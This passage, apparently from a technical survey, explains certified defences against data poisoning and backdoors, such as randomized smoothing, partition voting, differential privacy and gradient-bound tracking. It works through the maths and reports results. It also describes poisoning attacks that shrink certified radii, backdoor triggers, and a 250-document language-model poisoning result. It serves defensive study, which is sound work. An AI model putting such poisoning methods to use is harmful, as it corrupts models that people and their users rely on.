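Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard theorem for input smoothing. Take any classifier f and any input x, and add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every feature of x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often over all such noisy copies. Suppose f gives the top class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Then g returns the same answer for every input within a straight-line distance of

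R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. In an image whose values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach this distance by changing one value by 0.64, which is 163 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or by changing many values by much less.

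The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. An attacker who moves x by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The top class loses the most votes if f separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share of the votes then becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

In the example, a move of 0.3 cuts the top class from 90% of the votes to 75%, and a move of 0.64 cuts it to 50%. No other classifier with the same votes at x would lose more, so the bound applies to networks of any design. The bound can't be improved without knowing more about f, because a classifier with that flat boundary would change its answer just beyond R.

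Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, this procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ. On ImageNet, the method correctly classified and certified 49% of the test images at a radius of 0.5, and 12% at a radius of 3. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The classifier that did best at a radius of 0.5 had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and the one that did best at 3 had 44%.

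### Why a poisoned model can receive the same certificate

Like any proof about a fixed model, the theorem does not cover the training data. Cohen and colleagues point out that it assumes nothing about the base classifier f and holds however f was trained.

The network described earlier learned from corrupted labels to classify a certain kind of tumour as harmless. If it gives that answer for 90% of the noisy copies of a scan of such a tumour, then with σ = 0.5 the wrong answer gets a valid certificate with a radius of 0.64. A network that had learned to classify every scan as harmless would give the same answer for every noisy copy, so it would get the largest radius that the number of samples permits.

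A developer who measures certified accuracy on correctly labelled scans would notice these errors, but only if the test set includes enough of the affected cases.

Input smoothing gives some protection against backdoors, because a trigger is a change to the input. If a poisoned model classifies a clean image correctly with a certified radius of 1, then no trigger that changes the image by less than 1 can alter the answer, even if the attacker trained the model to respond to that trigger. But most visible triggers are larger. In a greyscale image, turning a three-by-three square of black pixels white changes the image by a distance of 3. The certificate also has to come from the clean image. If the defender sees only the image with the trigger, the procedure may certify the attacker's answer.

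### An attack on the certified radius

Poisoning can also shrink certified radii. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, designed an attack to reduce the average certified radius of a whole class. The attacker alters training images of that class but leaves the labels correct. Each pixel may change by at most 0.1 in MNIST and 0.03 in CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the changes are hard to see. The attack is a nested optimisation problem like those described earlier, in which the attacker minimises the certified radius.

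A one-dimensional example shows how poisoning can reduce the radius. Suppose one class lies at −1 and the other at 1, and a linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between, at 0. For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the distance to the boundary, so a test point at −1 has a radius of 1. Now the attacker moves the training examples of the first class from −1 to −1.5. The boundary moves to −0.25, and the clean test point's radius falls to 0.75. The new certificate is still valid, but for a classifier with a worse boundary. Mehra and colleagues proved that shifting every example as far as the budget allows is the best attack in a simple model of this kind.

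They tested the attack on the digit 8 in MNIST and on ships in CIFAR-10, training each network from scratch with five random seeds. They trained the victim networks with three methods intended to produce large certified radii. The simplest trains on images with added noise. MACER also rewards the network for a larger radius, and SmoothAdv trains on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier. The table gives results for σ = 0.25. "Certified" means the percentage of 500 test images from the target class that the smoothed classifier classified correctly with a radius above zero.

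| Class | Training method | Average radius, clean | Average radius, poisoned | Certified, clean | Certified, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | Added noise | 0.90 | 0.33 | 98.9 | 72.0 |
| Digit 8 | MACER | 0.92 | 0.43 | 99.6 | 79.8 |
| Digit 8 | SmoothAdv | 0.90 | 0.67 | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| Ships | Added noise | 0.52 | 0.06 | 85.8 | 26.8 |
| Ships | MACER | 0.59 | 0.38 | 83.8 | 72.4 |
| Ships | SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 0.27 | 78.8 | 55.8 |

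Mehra and colleagues summarise the effect as a reduction of more than 30%. The reduction is that large in 11 of their 15 comparisons, which include larger values of σ. The other four, all on MNIST, show falls of 25% to 27%. The largest fall, 89%, was for ships when the simplest training method was used.

Part of this fall is a loss of accuracy, because a misclassified image counts as having a radius of zero. If 26.8% of the ships have a positive radius and the average over all ships is 0.059, the average among those with a positive radius is about 0.22, compared with about 0.61 for the clean model. So the attack made the model wrong or undecided about most ships and also weakened the certificates on the ships it still recognised. The paper does not report how many of the wrong answers would have received a certificate.

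Training with noise is vulnerable to poison designed for it, though it had looked like a defence because it withstood an attack designed for ordinary training. That attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the target class from 93% to 0.4%, but a network trained on noisy images kept an accuracy of 88%. Poison made for one of the three methods of training with noise also worked against the other two, so the attacker does not have to know which one the victim uses. The attack on training with noise requires a lot of computation, and the researchers did not try it on ImageNet.

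### Randomising the training set

To get a guarantee about poisoning, the noise has to go into the training data. Treat training and prediction as a single function G, which takes a dataset D and a test input x and returns a class. The theorem for input smoothing applies to any function of its noisy input, and G is such a function, however complicated the training inside it may be. The procedure is:

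1. Make a random version of the training set, by changing labels, adding noise to features or drawing a random subset.
2. Train a model on this version only.
3. Record its prediction for x, and repeat from step 1 many times.
4. Return the most common prediction. If the vote is clear enough, calculate how far the training set could change without altering the result.

If the random changes are much larger than the attacker's, the random versions of the clean and poisoned datasets look much alike, so the two collections of models must vote similarly.

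The main versions of this method differ in what they randomise, which determines the attacks each can cover. The table follows the comparison by Rose and Oprea.

| Defence | What it randomises | What the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) | Labels | A limited number of labels |
| Bagging, by Jia and colleagues (2021) | Which examples each model sees | Anything about a limited number of examples |
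| BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues (2022) | The choice of examples, their labels and features | A limited number of examples, and a limited number of values in each one and in the test input |
| RAB, by Weber and colleagues (2023) | Features | The features of all examples, up to a total straight-line distance |

**Label noise.** Suppose there are two classes, and each label is flipped with probability 0.1. If an attacker changes one label in the original data, any particular noisy dataset becomes at most nine times as likely as before. If 5% of the models trained on noisy datasets gave the minority answer before the attack, at most 45% can give it afterwards, so the majority answer stays the same. For ten changed labels, the same argument gives a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, which is too large to guarantee anything. Exact calculations give a stronger guarantee because noisy datasets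 with such extreme ratios are very rare.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided training thousands of models by using classifiers based on linear regression, for which a formula directly bounds the result of the vote. According to Rose and Oprea, this method is efficient but its certificates are somewhat loose, and a large set of separately trained models could give tighter ones.

**Feature noise.** RAB adds bell-curve noise to every training image and can use the radius formula from input smoothing. The distance is now measured across the whole training set. If an attacker changes m images by a distance of ε each, the total distance is

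ε√m

With 10,000 models and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most about 3.2σ. If σ = 1 and ε = 1, the certificate can therefore cover at most ten altered images. A larger σ would cover more, but at σ = 1 the noise is already as large as the full range from black to white.

**Random subsets.** Bagging trains each model on k examples drawn at random from the n available, with the same example allowed to appear more than once. The attacker controls m of the n examples. The chance that a subset contains at least one of them is

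q = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k

Models trained on the other subsets are unaffected. At worst, every affected model switches from the top class to the runner-up, which lowers the top class's share of the votes by q and raises the runner-up's by q. The answer is therefore safe if

pA − pB > 2q

If 60 of 60,000 images are poisoned and each model trains on 100 images, q is 9.5%, and the top class needs a lead of more than 19 percentage points. With 600 poisoned images, q is 63%, and even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. This version can certify predictions against at most 414 poisoned images, or 0.69% of the dataset. Smaller subsets raise the limit, to about 2.3% for 30 images per model, but each model then trains on less data.

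The argument does not depend on how much the attacker changed each example, so it covers images with any content and any label, but the guarantee is no stronger when the changes are tiny.

**Subsets and noise together.** BagFlip draws a random subset of the training data and then randomly changes some of the values in it. A subset with one slightly altered image no longer counts as entirely lost, because the noise may hide the alteration. But BagFlip counts how many values the attacker has changed, not by how much. An attacker who makes every pixel slightly brighter has changed every value, and BagFlip then certifies no more than bagging does. BagFlip also treats the label as one more feature, so it can cover altered labels only when labels and features have the same number of possible values, which excludes black-and-white images in ten classes.

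### Cleaning the noisy images before training

Models learn poorly from very noisy images. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, therefore add noise to the training images and then remove it before training with a ready-made diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise back into realistic pictures. The threat model covers small changes to the images but not to their labels, and the budget is the sum of the changes to all images.

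Cleaning the images with a diffusion model does not weaken the proof, because the cleaning and the training together form one function of the noisy data, and the theorem holds for any such function. But the diffusion model must not have been trained on the suspect images, or the poison could reach the classifiers without passing through the noise.

The same condition raises a problem with one of the paper's refinements. To recover lost accuracy, Hong and colleagues suggest starting with a few rounds of training on the original, possibly poisoned images, or with a model already trained elsewhere. They state that the guarantee holds in both cases, but the theorem covers only the second, and only if that model is clean. Training on the original images lets the poison affect the model without the added noise.

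The team trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers in 1.7 days on one graphics processor, at 15 seconds each. Their accuracy on ordinary images ranged from 92% down to 58%, depending on the amount of noise. The researchers describe their results as the first non-trivial certificates against clean-label poisoning.

They also tested the defence against seven known attacks, which succeeded in 0% to 16% of trials. In one fine-tuning test with σ = 0.1, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. The certificates do not explain these results. With σ = 0.1, even 10,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only about 0.32. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, which the tests adapt, the attacker may change every pixel of 25 images by up to 8 out of 255. That can move one image by a distance of 1.7, and the sum over all 25 can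 reach 43. The defence stopped an attack far larger than its certificates cover, but a better attack of the same size might succeed.

### One framework for several kinds of noise

Each of these defences needed its own proof, and a new combination of noise and threat model would normally need another. Rose and Oprea propose a framework that builds such proofs from standard parts. It draws a random subset of the training set, adds noise to the features and labels of the chosen examples and to the test input, and takes a vote. The attacker may replace examples within the budget but may not add or delete any.

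The proofs measure how different the randomised data becomes when an attacker changes the original. Let P be the distribution of randomised data that comes from the clean dataset and P′ the distribution that comes from a poisoned one. An f-divergence is a measure of the form

D(P′‖P) = average over P of f(P′(z)/P(z))

where z is a possible randomised dataset and f is a convex function (one whose graph bends upwards or is straight) with f(1) = 0. If the two distributions are identical, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is 0. The choice f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives the total variation distance, written τ. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P′ and P assign to any event.

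"The model answers *seven*" is such an event, so its probability can change by at most τ. The top class's probability, pA, can fall by at most τ and the runner-up's, pB, can rise by at most τ, so poisoning cannot change the answer if pA − pB > 2τ. For bagging without noise, τ is at most q, the chance of drawing a poisoned example, which gives the earlier bagging rule, pA − pB > 2q.

With added noise, a poisoned example in the subset does less harm. Suppose each model sees k examples, s of them poisoned, and each poisoned example has moved by at most ε. Their total distance is at most ε√s, and with bell-curve noise the framework gives

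τ ≤ Σ P(s) · [2Φ(ε√s/(2σ)) − 1], summing over s from 0 to k

where P(s) is the probability of drawing s poisoned examples. The 600 poisoned images that defeated plain bagging can serve as a test. If each has moved by at most 1 and σ = 1, τ is at most 0.29, compared with 0.63 for bagging alone. A lead of 58 percentage points is now enough, where previously no lead was. For a backdoor, the formula replaces ε√s with the square root of ε²s plus the square of the trigger's size.

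Total variation alone can be too pessimistic, so the full method uses a family of f-divergences that compare P′ with different multiples of P. If the framework could calculate these divergences exactly, no procedure that used only the votes could certify more. In practice, its formula treats each model as if it revealed which examples it was trained on. Real models usually don't, so they may be more robust than the certificate shows. Rose and Oprea found that BagFlip's certificates rely on the same assumption, and their framework reproduces those certificates exactly.

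### What the combined certificates achieve

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 small networks for each test on MNIST and 1,000 for each on CIFAR-10. They also used easier two-class versions, with ones and sevens from MNIST and aeroplanes and birds from CIFAR-10. They limited the chance of even one false certificate across a whole test set to at most 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of error for each image, which could mean about ten false certificates among 10,000.

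In the backdoor tests on ones and sevens, the attacker could move each poisoned training image and the test image by a distance of 1. RAB could not certify any predictions once more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. The new method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% poisoned, which is about 260 images. It does better because it trains each model on a random subset. RAB's noise has to hide all 260 altered images in every training run, while a random subset of 100 images will contain only about two of them.

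The certified accuracy of 45% is lower than the roughly 50% that a program would score in this test by always answering "one", and poisoning cannot affect such a program because it ignores the training data. The smoothed predictor is much more useful when nobody attacks, but the certificate does not guarantee that it stays better than this program under attack. The certificate also covers only small triggers. Within a distance of 1, an attacker can turn one black pixel white or change every pixel by about 9 out of 255. A white square of two by two pixels on a black background has a distance of 2, so the certificate does not cover even a small version of the classic visible trigger.

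Limiting the size of each change helped only when the limit was strict. On MNIST, the certificates covered many more poisoned images than bagging did when the limit was 1, but the advantage had almost disappeared at a limit of 2. Larger changes require more noise, and enough noise damages the models so much that training on subsets without noise works better.

Label noise was harder to use and improved on bagging only in the two-class tasks, probably because a training image stays recognisable after moderate noise while a flipped label is wrong. When the classes were ones and sevens, strong noise on both images and labels, with 30 images per model, extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set. Bagging with subsets of that size cannot exceed about 2.3%.

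### Which predictor the proof is about

For training-set smoothing, the proved statement has the following form. Let g(D, x) be the most common answer over all random versions of the dataset D and the input x. With a probability of at least 99.9% over the random sampling,

g(D′, x′) = g(D, x) for every D′ and x′ within the budget

The 99.9% refers to the randomness in the defender's draws, which affects how well a limited number of models can estimate the vote. It isn't the probability that an attack will fail. A valid certificate covers every attack within the budget, even by an attacker who knows the whole procedure. As with the other guarantees of this kind, the unchanged answer may still be wrong. An attacker might also make the vote so close that the defender gets no certificate.

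Critics of randomised smoothing are right that input smoothing has no guarantee against poisoning, apart from limited protection against small triggers. But training-set smoothing does have a theorem about corrupted training data, and for bagging the proof is short enough to check by hand. The critics' complaint still applies if a developer uses such a method to train one network and deploys it alone, because the theorem covers only the networks' combined vote, not the weights of any one of them. Any one of the 10,000 networks might have drawn several poisoned examples and learned a backdoor. Proofs about the weights require methods that follow a single training run.

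This matters because developers would prefer to pay for only one training run. Hong and colleagues report that, in attack tests, as little as one run on cleaned images stopped the poisoning. Because this evidence comes from tests, the cleaned network is an empirical defence, however closely its training resembles the certified procedure.

Whether the vote is practical depends mainly on how much data each model trains on. If 250 documents in a large text collection are poisoned, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and each model trains on a random thousandth of the documents, about 22% of the models will train on at least one poisoned document, whatever the size of the collection. The top answer then needs a lead of about 44 percentage points. A thousand such models would together train on only as much text as one ordinary model, but each would learn from only a thousandth of it. Voting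 also requires answers that fall into a few countable classes, and a language model's free-form replies do not.

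## Guarantees from voting and from differential privacy

Bagging draws its subsets at random, so a limited number of models can only estimate the vote, and every certificate has a small chance of being false. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) removed this uncertainty by dividing the data according to a fixed rule.

### A fixed split and a vote

The method has three steps:

1. Use a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each training example into a whole number, to assign the example to one of k parts.
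2. Train one model on each part, with the examples in a fixed order and a fixed random seed.
3. Give a new input to all k models and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed list.

For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and take the remainder. If the pixel values sum to 7,310 and k is 250, the remainder is 60, so the image goes to part 60. The assignment depends only on the image itself. If the developer instead put the first 200 images in the file into part 1, the next 200 into part 2 and so on, one image inserted at the top would shift all the others and could change every part.

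The proof of the guarantee follows directly. An inserted example enters one part, and a removed example leaves one part. The other models train on exactly the same data as before, in the same order and with the same seed, so their votes stay the same. At worst, the one affected model switches from the top class to the runner-up. The top class loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the gap between them shrinks by two. If the top class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is therefore safe against r insertions or removals whenever

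2r < n₁ − n₂

Suppose that 180 of 250 models classify a scan as benign and 70 as malignant. After 54 changes, the vote is at worst 126 to 124, still in favour of "benign". A 55th change could produce a tie, which "benign" would win only if it came first in the list. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. The answer is therefore guaranteed to stay the same for up to 27 replacements.

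As with bagging, the inserted examples may have any content. The proof also holds if the attacker knows the hash function and designs examples to land in particular parts, because it already assumes that every change alters a different vote in the most harmful way. It covers backdoors too, as Wang and Feizi (2023) explain in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*. If the vote on an input containing a trigger is clear enough, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer, so the trigger can cause an error only if it would also cause one in models that had never trained on the poison.

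### What small training sets cost

Even a unanimous vote of k models cannot guarantee a prediction against more than k/2 changes. A larger k raises this limit but leaves each model with less training data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals that the method could certify for at least half of the test images.

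| Dataset | Number of models | Average accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes certified for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

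Voting recovers much of the accuracy that the separate models lose. On handwritten digits, 3,000 models that are wrong about half the time reach a useful 93% accuracy together. The loss is severe on CIFAR-10, where the undefended networks in earlier sections were over 90% accurate. Moving from 50 models to 250 raised the maximum number of changes a certificate could cover from 25 to 125, but the votes were so much more divided that the typical certificate covered fewer changes.

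If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can avoid most of this loss. In a second version of the method, every model uses features learned from all the images without their labels, and only the labels are divided into parts. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 89.0%, and half of the test images had certificates against 392 flipped labels. This version would suit a hospital that trusts its scans and buys the labels from an outside firm, but it wouldn't help a developer who scrapes both images and labels from the web.

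Splitting the data reduces accuracy most for rare classes. Suppose that 50 of a million hospital records concern a rare disease and the hospital trains 250 models. About 82% of the models will have no example of the disease, so they cannot learn to diagnose it. If they all vote for a common disease and the others vote correctly, the wrong diagnosis wins by about 205 votes to 45. It is then certified against about 80 changes to the training data, which is more than the number of genuine records of the rare disease. The traffic signs provide some related evidence, since splitting the data into 100 parts left each model with about nine images per class, and the accuracy of the vote fell to 56%.

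A developer might try to make up for the lack of data by starting every model from the same pretrained network. The certificate would then cover only the data used to train the models after that. If the pretrained network had a backdoor, all 250 models could inherit it and vote together for the attacker's class.

### Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election

Later methods get larger certificates from the same amount of data per model. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) divides the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. With 4,000 pieces, for example, it trains 4,000 models on 16 pieces each, so each model still trains on 1/250 of the data and each piece is used by 16 models.

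One inserted example can now affect 16 votes out of 4,000, the same proportion as one out of 250. The guarantee improves because it takes into account how those 16 models already vote. Changing a model's vote to the runner-up reduces the gap by two if the model voted for the top class, by one if it voted for a third class, and by nothing if it already voted for the runner-up. Suppose ten of the 16 vote for the top class, four for the runner-up and two for other classes. The insertion can then reduce the gap by at most 10 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 22 votes, not 32. The certificate uses the worst case, in which the attacker picks the pieces where this number is largest.

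*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes how the votes are counted, because an ordinary count wastes the votes of models that choose neither of the top two classes. It finds the top two and then has every model choose between them, using the scores that each network calculates for all classes.

If 250 models give 100 votes to class A, 70 to B, 50 to C and 30 to D, an ordinary vote is safe against 14 changes. If 50 of the 80 models that chose C or D prefer A to B, A wins a run-off against B by 150 to 100, a result that is safe against 24 changes. But the attacker could also keep A out of the run-off by pushing both B and C past A in the first round, which would take 27 changes here, or could get C into the run-off in place of B if C would beat A there. The certificate has to use whichever attack needs the fewest changes.

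The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, when each model trains on one 250th of the data. In the last row, 16 models with different random seeds train on each part, and their averaged scores determine that part's one vote.

| Method | Models trained | 10 changes | 20 changes | 40 changes | 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 250 | 44.3 | 34.0 | 19.0 | 13.6 |
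| Finite Aggregation | 4,000 | 46.5 | 37.6 | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 4,000 | 48.3 | 40.7 | 26.4 | 20.5 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation with run-off, 16 models per part | 4,000 | 46.9 | 39.5 | 25.5 | 19.8 |

Using 16 times as many models brings only modest gains. On one graphics processor, 250 models took about three hours to train and 4,000 took about 47 hours. The run-off adds no training time.

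Rezaei and colleagues also report a much larger gain, which needs independent confirmation. With 50 parts and 20 changes, the method in the last row certified 27.5% of CIFAR-10 images with 16 models trained on each part and 47.6% with 32. On traffic signs, the same doubling raised the figure only from 58.0% to 58.4%.

All these percentages allow the attacker a separate attack for each test image. A single poisoned dataset would usually do less harm. With 50 parts and one insertion or removal, Wang and colleagues could certify 67.9% of the images individually, but they proved that no single change could bring overall accuracy below 68.8%.

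### Larger datasets and language models

Wang and Feizi tested Deep Partition Aggregation on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. One network trained on all the images chose the right class out of 1,000 for 52.5% of test images. A vote of three networks was right for 35.9%, and a vote of 16 for 18.3%. Those 16 networks can certify an answer against at most eight changes. Accuracy fell less on the easier task of ranking the right class among the top 100, from 97.0% with one network to 83.2% with 16.

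Computing time was less of a problem than accuracy. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as they added more, so training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large network. Classifying the 50,000 test images took about six times as long.

They suggest estimating the largest useful number of parts by dividing the number of examples in the dataset by the number one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. With a million examples and a model that needs 10,000, this gives 100 parts and certificates of up to 50 changes. The same ratio sets the limit in the lethal dose conjecture.

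The vote also weakened some attacks far more than its certificates guarantee. When the trigger was a single black pixel and 1,281 training images were poisoned, the attack's success rate fell from 67% with one network to 0.4% with 16. With a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and 128 poisoned images, it fell only from 95% to 84%. Wang and Feizi attribute the weakening to the smaller number of poisoned images per network, which fell from 1,281 to about 80 in the single-pixel test, while the poisoned share of each part stayed the same. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Splitting the data might therefore weaken backdoors in language models too, though the theorem would not guarantee it.

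A certificate against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would require at least 500 models, even if all of them agreed. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for their largest model among 500 models would give each about 520 million. At the same ratio of text to parameters, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size. Training all 500 would take less compute than training the large model, but none of them would have its abilities.

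### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy limits each example's influence by adding randomness to training. It was originally designed to prevent anyone who examines a trained model from telling with confidence whether a particular person's record was used. A model trained this way cannot depend heavily on any one record, genuine or poisoned.

Let M be a random training procedure. It satisfies pure ε-privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example and for any set of outcomes B,

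P(M(D) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ B)

An outcome could be that the trained model classifies a certain scan as benign. To cover k changes, imagine making them one at a time. Each step multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so all k steps together multiply it by at most

e^(kε)

With ε = 0.1 and ten changes, the factor is e, or about 2.7. If clean training has a 2% chance of producing a model that misses a certain tumour, an attacker who changes ten examples can raise this to at most 5.4%. With ε = 1, the factor for ten changes is about 22,000. The bound on the same 2% is then 44,000%, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 100%. The factor depends only on the product kε, so it is the same for 100 changes at ε = 0.1.

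The same factor applies to average loss. If a private procedure has an expected error rate of 4% on clean data, ten changes to that data at ε = 0.1 can raise it to at most 10.9%. Rose and Oprea report that Ma and colleagues (2019) used this kind of stability to certify overall accuracy. Such a result bounds an average over training runs and test cases, so it does not show that any particular patient's diagnosis is safe.

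To certify a single prediction, the developer can train many models privately and take the majority answer. With two classes, suppose that a share p of training runs give the top answer. An attacker can raise the share giving the other answer from 1 − p to at most e^(kε)(1 − p), so the majority is safe if

e^(kε) · (1 − p) < ½

If p is 90%, this covers 16 changes at ε = 0.1 but only one at ε = 1. A developer who deploys just one of these models gets a weaker guarantee, because after 16 changes at ε = 0.1, the chance that this model gives the other answer could be almost 50%.

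### Private training of neural networks

The usual way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, the gradient clipping with noise described earlier. It satisfies a slightly weaker condition with a second number, δ:

P(M(D) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ B) + δ

Over k changes, the δ terms accumulate to

δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

If δ is 0.00001, this is about 0.0002 for ten changes at ε = 0.1, which is negligible, but about 0.13 at ε = 1.

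A single pair (ε, δ) describes a procedure only crudely, because the same procedure satisfies many pairs. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the procedure's whole privacy profile, the curve that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. The method handles each mixture of additions and removals separately, so certifying 100 changes involves 101 cases. For each case, a program combines the profiles of all the training steps and checks whether the vote is clear enough. The paper proves that no certificate based only on the votes could be stronger for DP-SGD.

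The paper also reports an error in earlier work. When Liu and colleagues (2023) extended Ma and colleagues' approach to individual predictions, they did not account for how an attacker's influence on each step grows with the number of changed examples. A certificate based on a faulty proof may be false, and testing with attacks might never reveal the error.

For heavy noise, the paper finds that DP-SGD behaves much like simple bell-curve noise. This leads to a rough formula for the number of changes that a two-class vote can withstand:

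Φ⁻¹(p) · σ / (γ√T)

Here σ is the amount of noise relative to the clipping limit, γ is the share of the data used at each step, and T is the number of steps. With σ = 10, γ = 1%, eight passes through the data (800 steps) and 90% agreement, the formula gives about 45 changes. Four times as many passes would halve this number, because the poison can influence the model at every step. More noise would raise it but make the models less accurate, which usually lowers p.

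In Geiping and colleagues' earlier test of clipping with noise, the logo backdoor still succeeded 94% of the time with about 2,500 poisoned images, a number outside the certified range. Even at ε = 0.01, a very strong privacy setting, the factor for 2,500 changes is e²⁵, or about 70 billion. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee can therefore hold even when an attack of that size succeeds.

Privacy profiles can also be used to combine different defences. One theorem in the 2026 paper combines Deep Partition Aggregation with noise on the test input, to defend against a backdoor whose trigger changes the input slightly. Suppose there are 250 models and two classes, and the top class gets 90% of the votes over many noisy copies of the input. Twenty inserted examples can affect 8% of the models. At worst, all of these had voted for the top class, which leaves it with 82 of the remaining 92 percentage points,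 or 89% of the unaffected votes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula for input smoothing shows that a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 0.25 can lower this share to 77%. The top class therefore keeps at least 0.92 × 77%, or about 71% of all votes, which is still a majority, so the prediction does not change.

The experiments in *Provable Robustness* use only MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to the paper, certifying DP-SGD requires training many models, and the guarantees can reduce accuracy.

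### Training shared between institutions

In federated learning, a dishonest hospital can send altered parameter changes, which a limit on corrupted records does not cover. Differential privacy can cover them, because its definition can treat a hospital's whole contribution as one "example". The central server clips each hospital's update and adds noise, and k is then the number of dishonest hospitals. With one dishonest hospital and ε = 1, the factor is only 2.7, whatever that hospital sends. Rose and Oprea report that Xie and colleagues (2023) studied robustness from privacy in federated learning.

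Concealing one patient among a million takes little noise, but concealing one hospital among ten may take so much that the shared model learns very little from any hospital. The guarantee also depends on an honest server, since the server does the clipping and adds the noise.

### Why a finished model gets no certificate

Both methods certify a learning procedure that the developer has changed in advance. A bank that has already trained one fraud detector on all its data in the usual way has no separate models whose votes it could count. It could split the data and train 250 new detectors, but the certificate would apply to their vote and not to the original detector. Adding noise to the original detector's parameters would not make it differentially private unless someone could first prove a limit on how far a single example might have moved them. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) look for such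 limits by analysing the training algorithm instead of replacing it.

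## Proofs about an ordinary training run

A developer who trains one network in the usual way can calculate how far poisoning could have moved its parameters. Abstract Gradient Training, which Sosnin and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs a second calculation alongside the training to find the lower and upper limits described in the first section for each parameter. Unlike certificates from voting and smoothing, this one applies to the single network that the developer deploys.

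### Updating the limits

Before training, the two limits for each parameter are equal, because the attacker cannot change the starting parameters. Suppose each batch contains b examples, of which the attacker may have altered up to n. For each batch and each parameter, the program does the following:

1. For every example, it finds the smallest and largest gradient that the unaltered example could produce if the parameters lay anywhere within their current limits.
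2. It repeats this calculation with the example altered as far as the budget permits.
3. It adds up the largest gradients from step 1, adds the n greatest increases that altering examples could cause, and divides by b. This gives the highest possible average gradient. The same calculation with the smallest gradients gives the lowest.
4. It updates the lower limit with the highest average gradient and the upper limit with the lowest.

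If uᵢ is the largest gradient of example i when unaltered and vᵢ the largest when altered, then

highest average gradient = (1/b) · [ Σ uᵢ + the sum of the n largest values of (vᵢ − uᵢ) ]

new lower limit = old lower limit − α · (highest average gradient)

Step 1 accounts for poison in earlier batches, which may already have moved the parameters, and step 2 accounts for poison in the current batch. The proof is by induction over the updates. The limits are correct at the start, and if they are correct before an update, they are correct after it, because no permitted batch can produce an average gradient outside the calculated range.

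In a neural network, the gradient depends on every layer. The simplest way to find its range is interval arithmetic, which applies each operation to ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if one number lies between 1 and 2 and another lies between −1 and 3, their product lies between −2 and 6. The program passes ranges forwards through the network to find the possible outputs, then backwards to find the possible gradients. Sosnin and colleagues also adapted CROWN, a method for certifying fixed networks that encloses each unit's response between two straight lines. CROWN tended to give narrower limits in deeper networks, while interval arithmetic sometimes did better in shallow, wide ones. The program therefore uses both for the forward pass and keeps the narrower limits.

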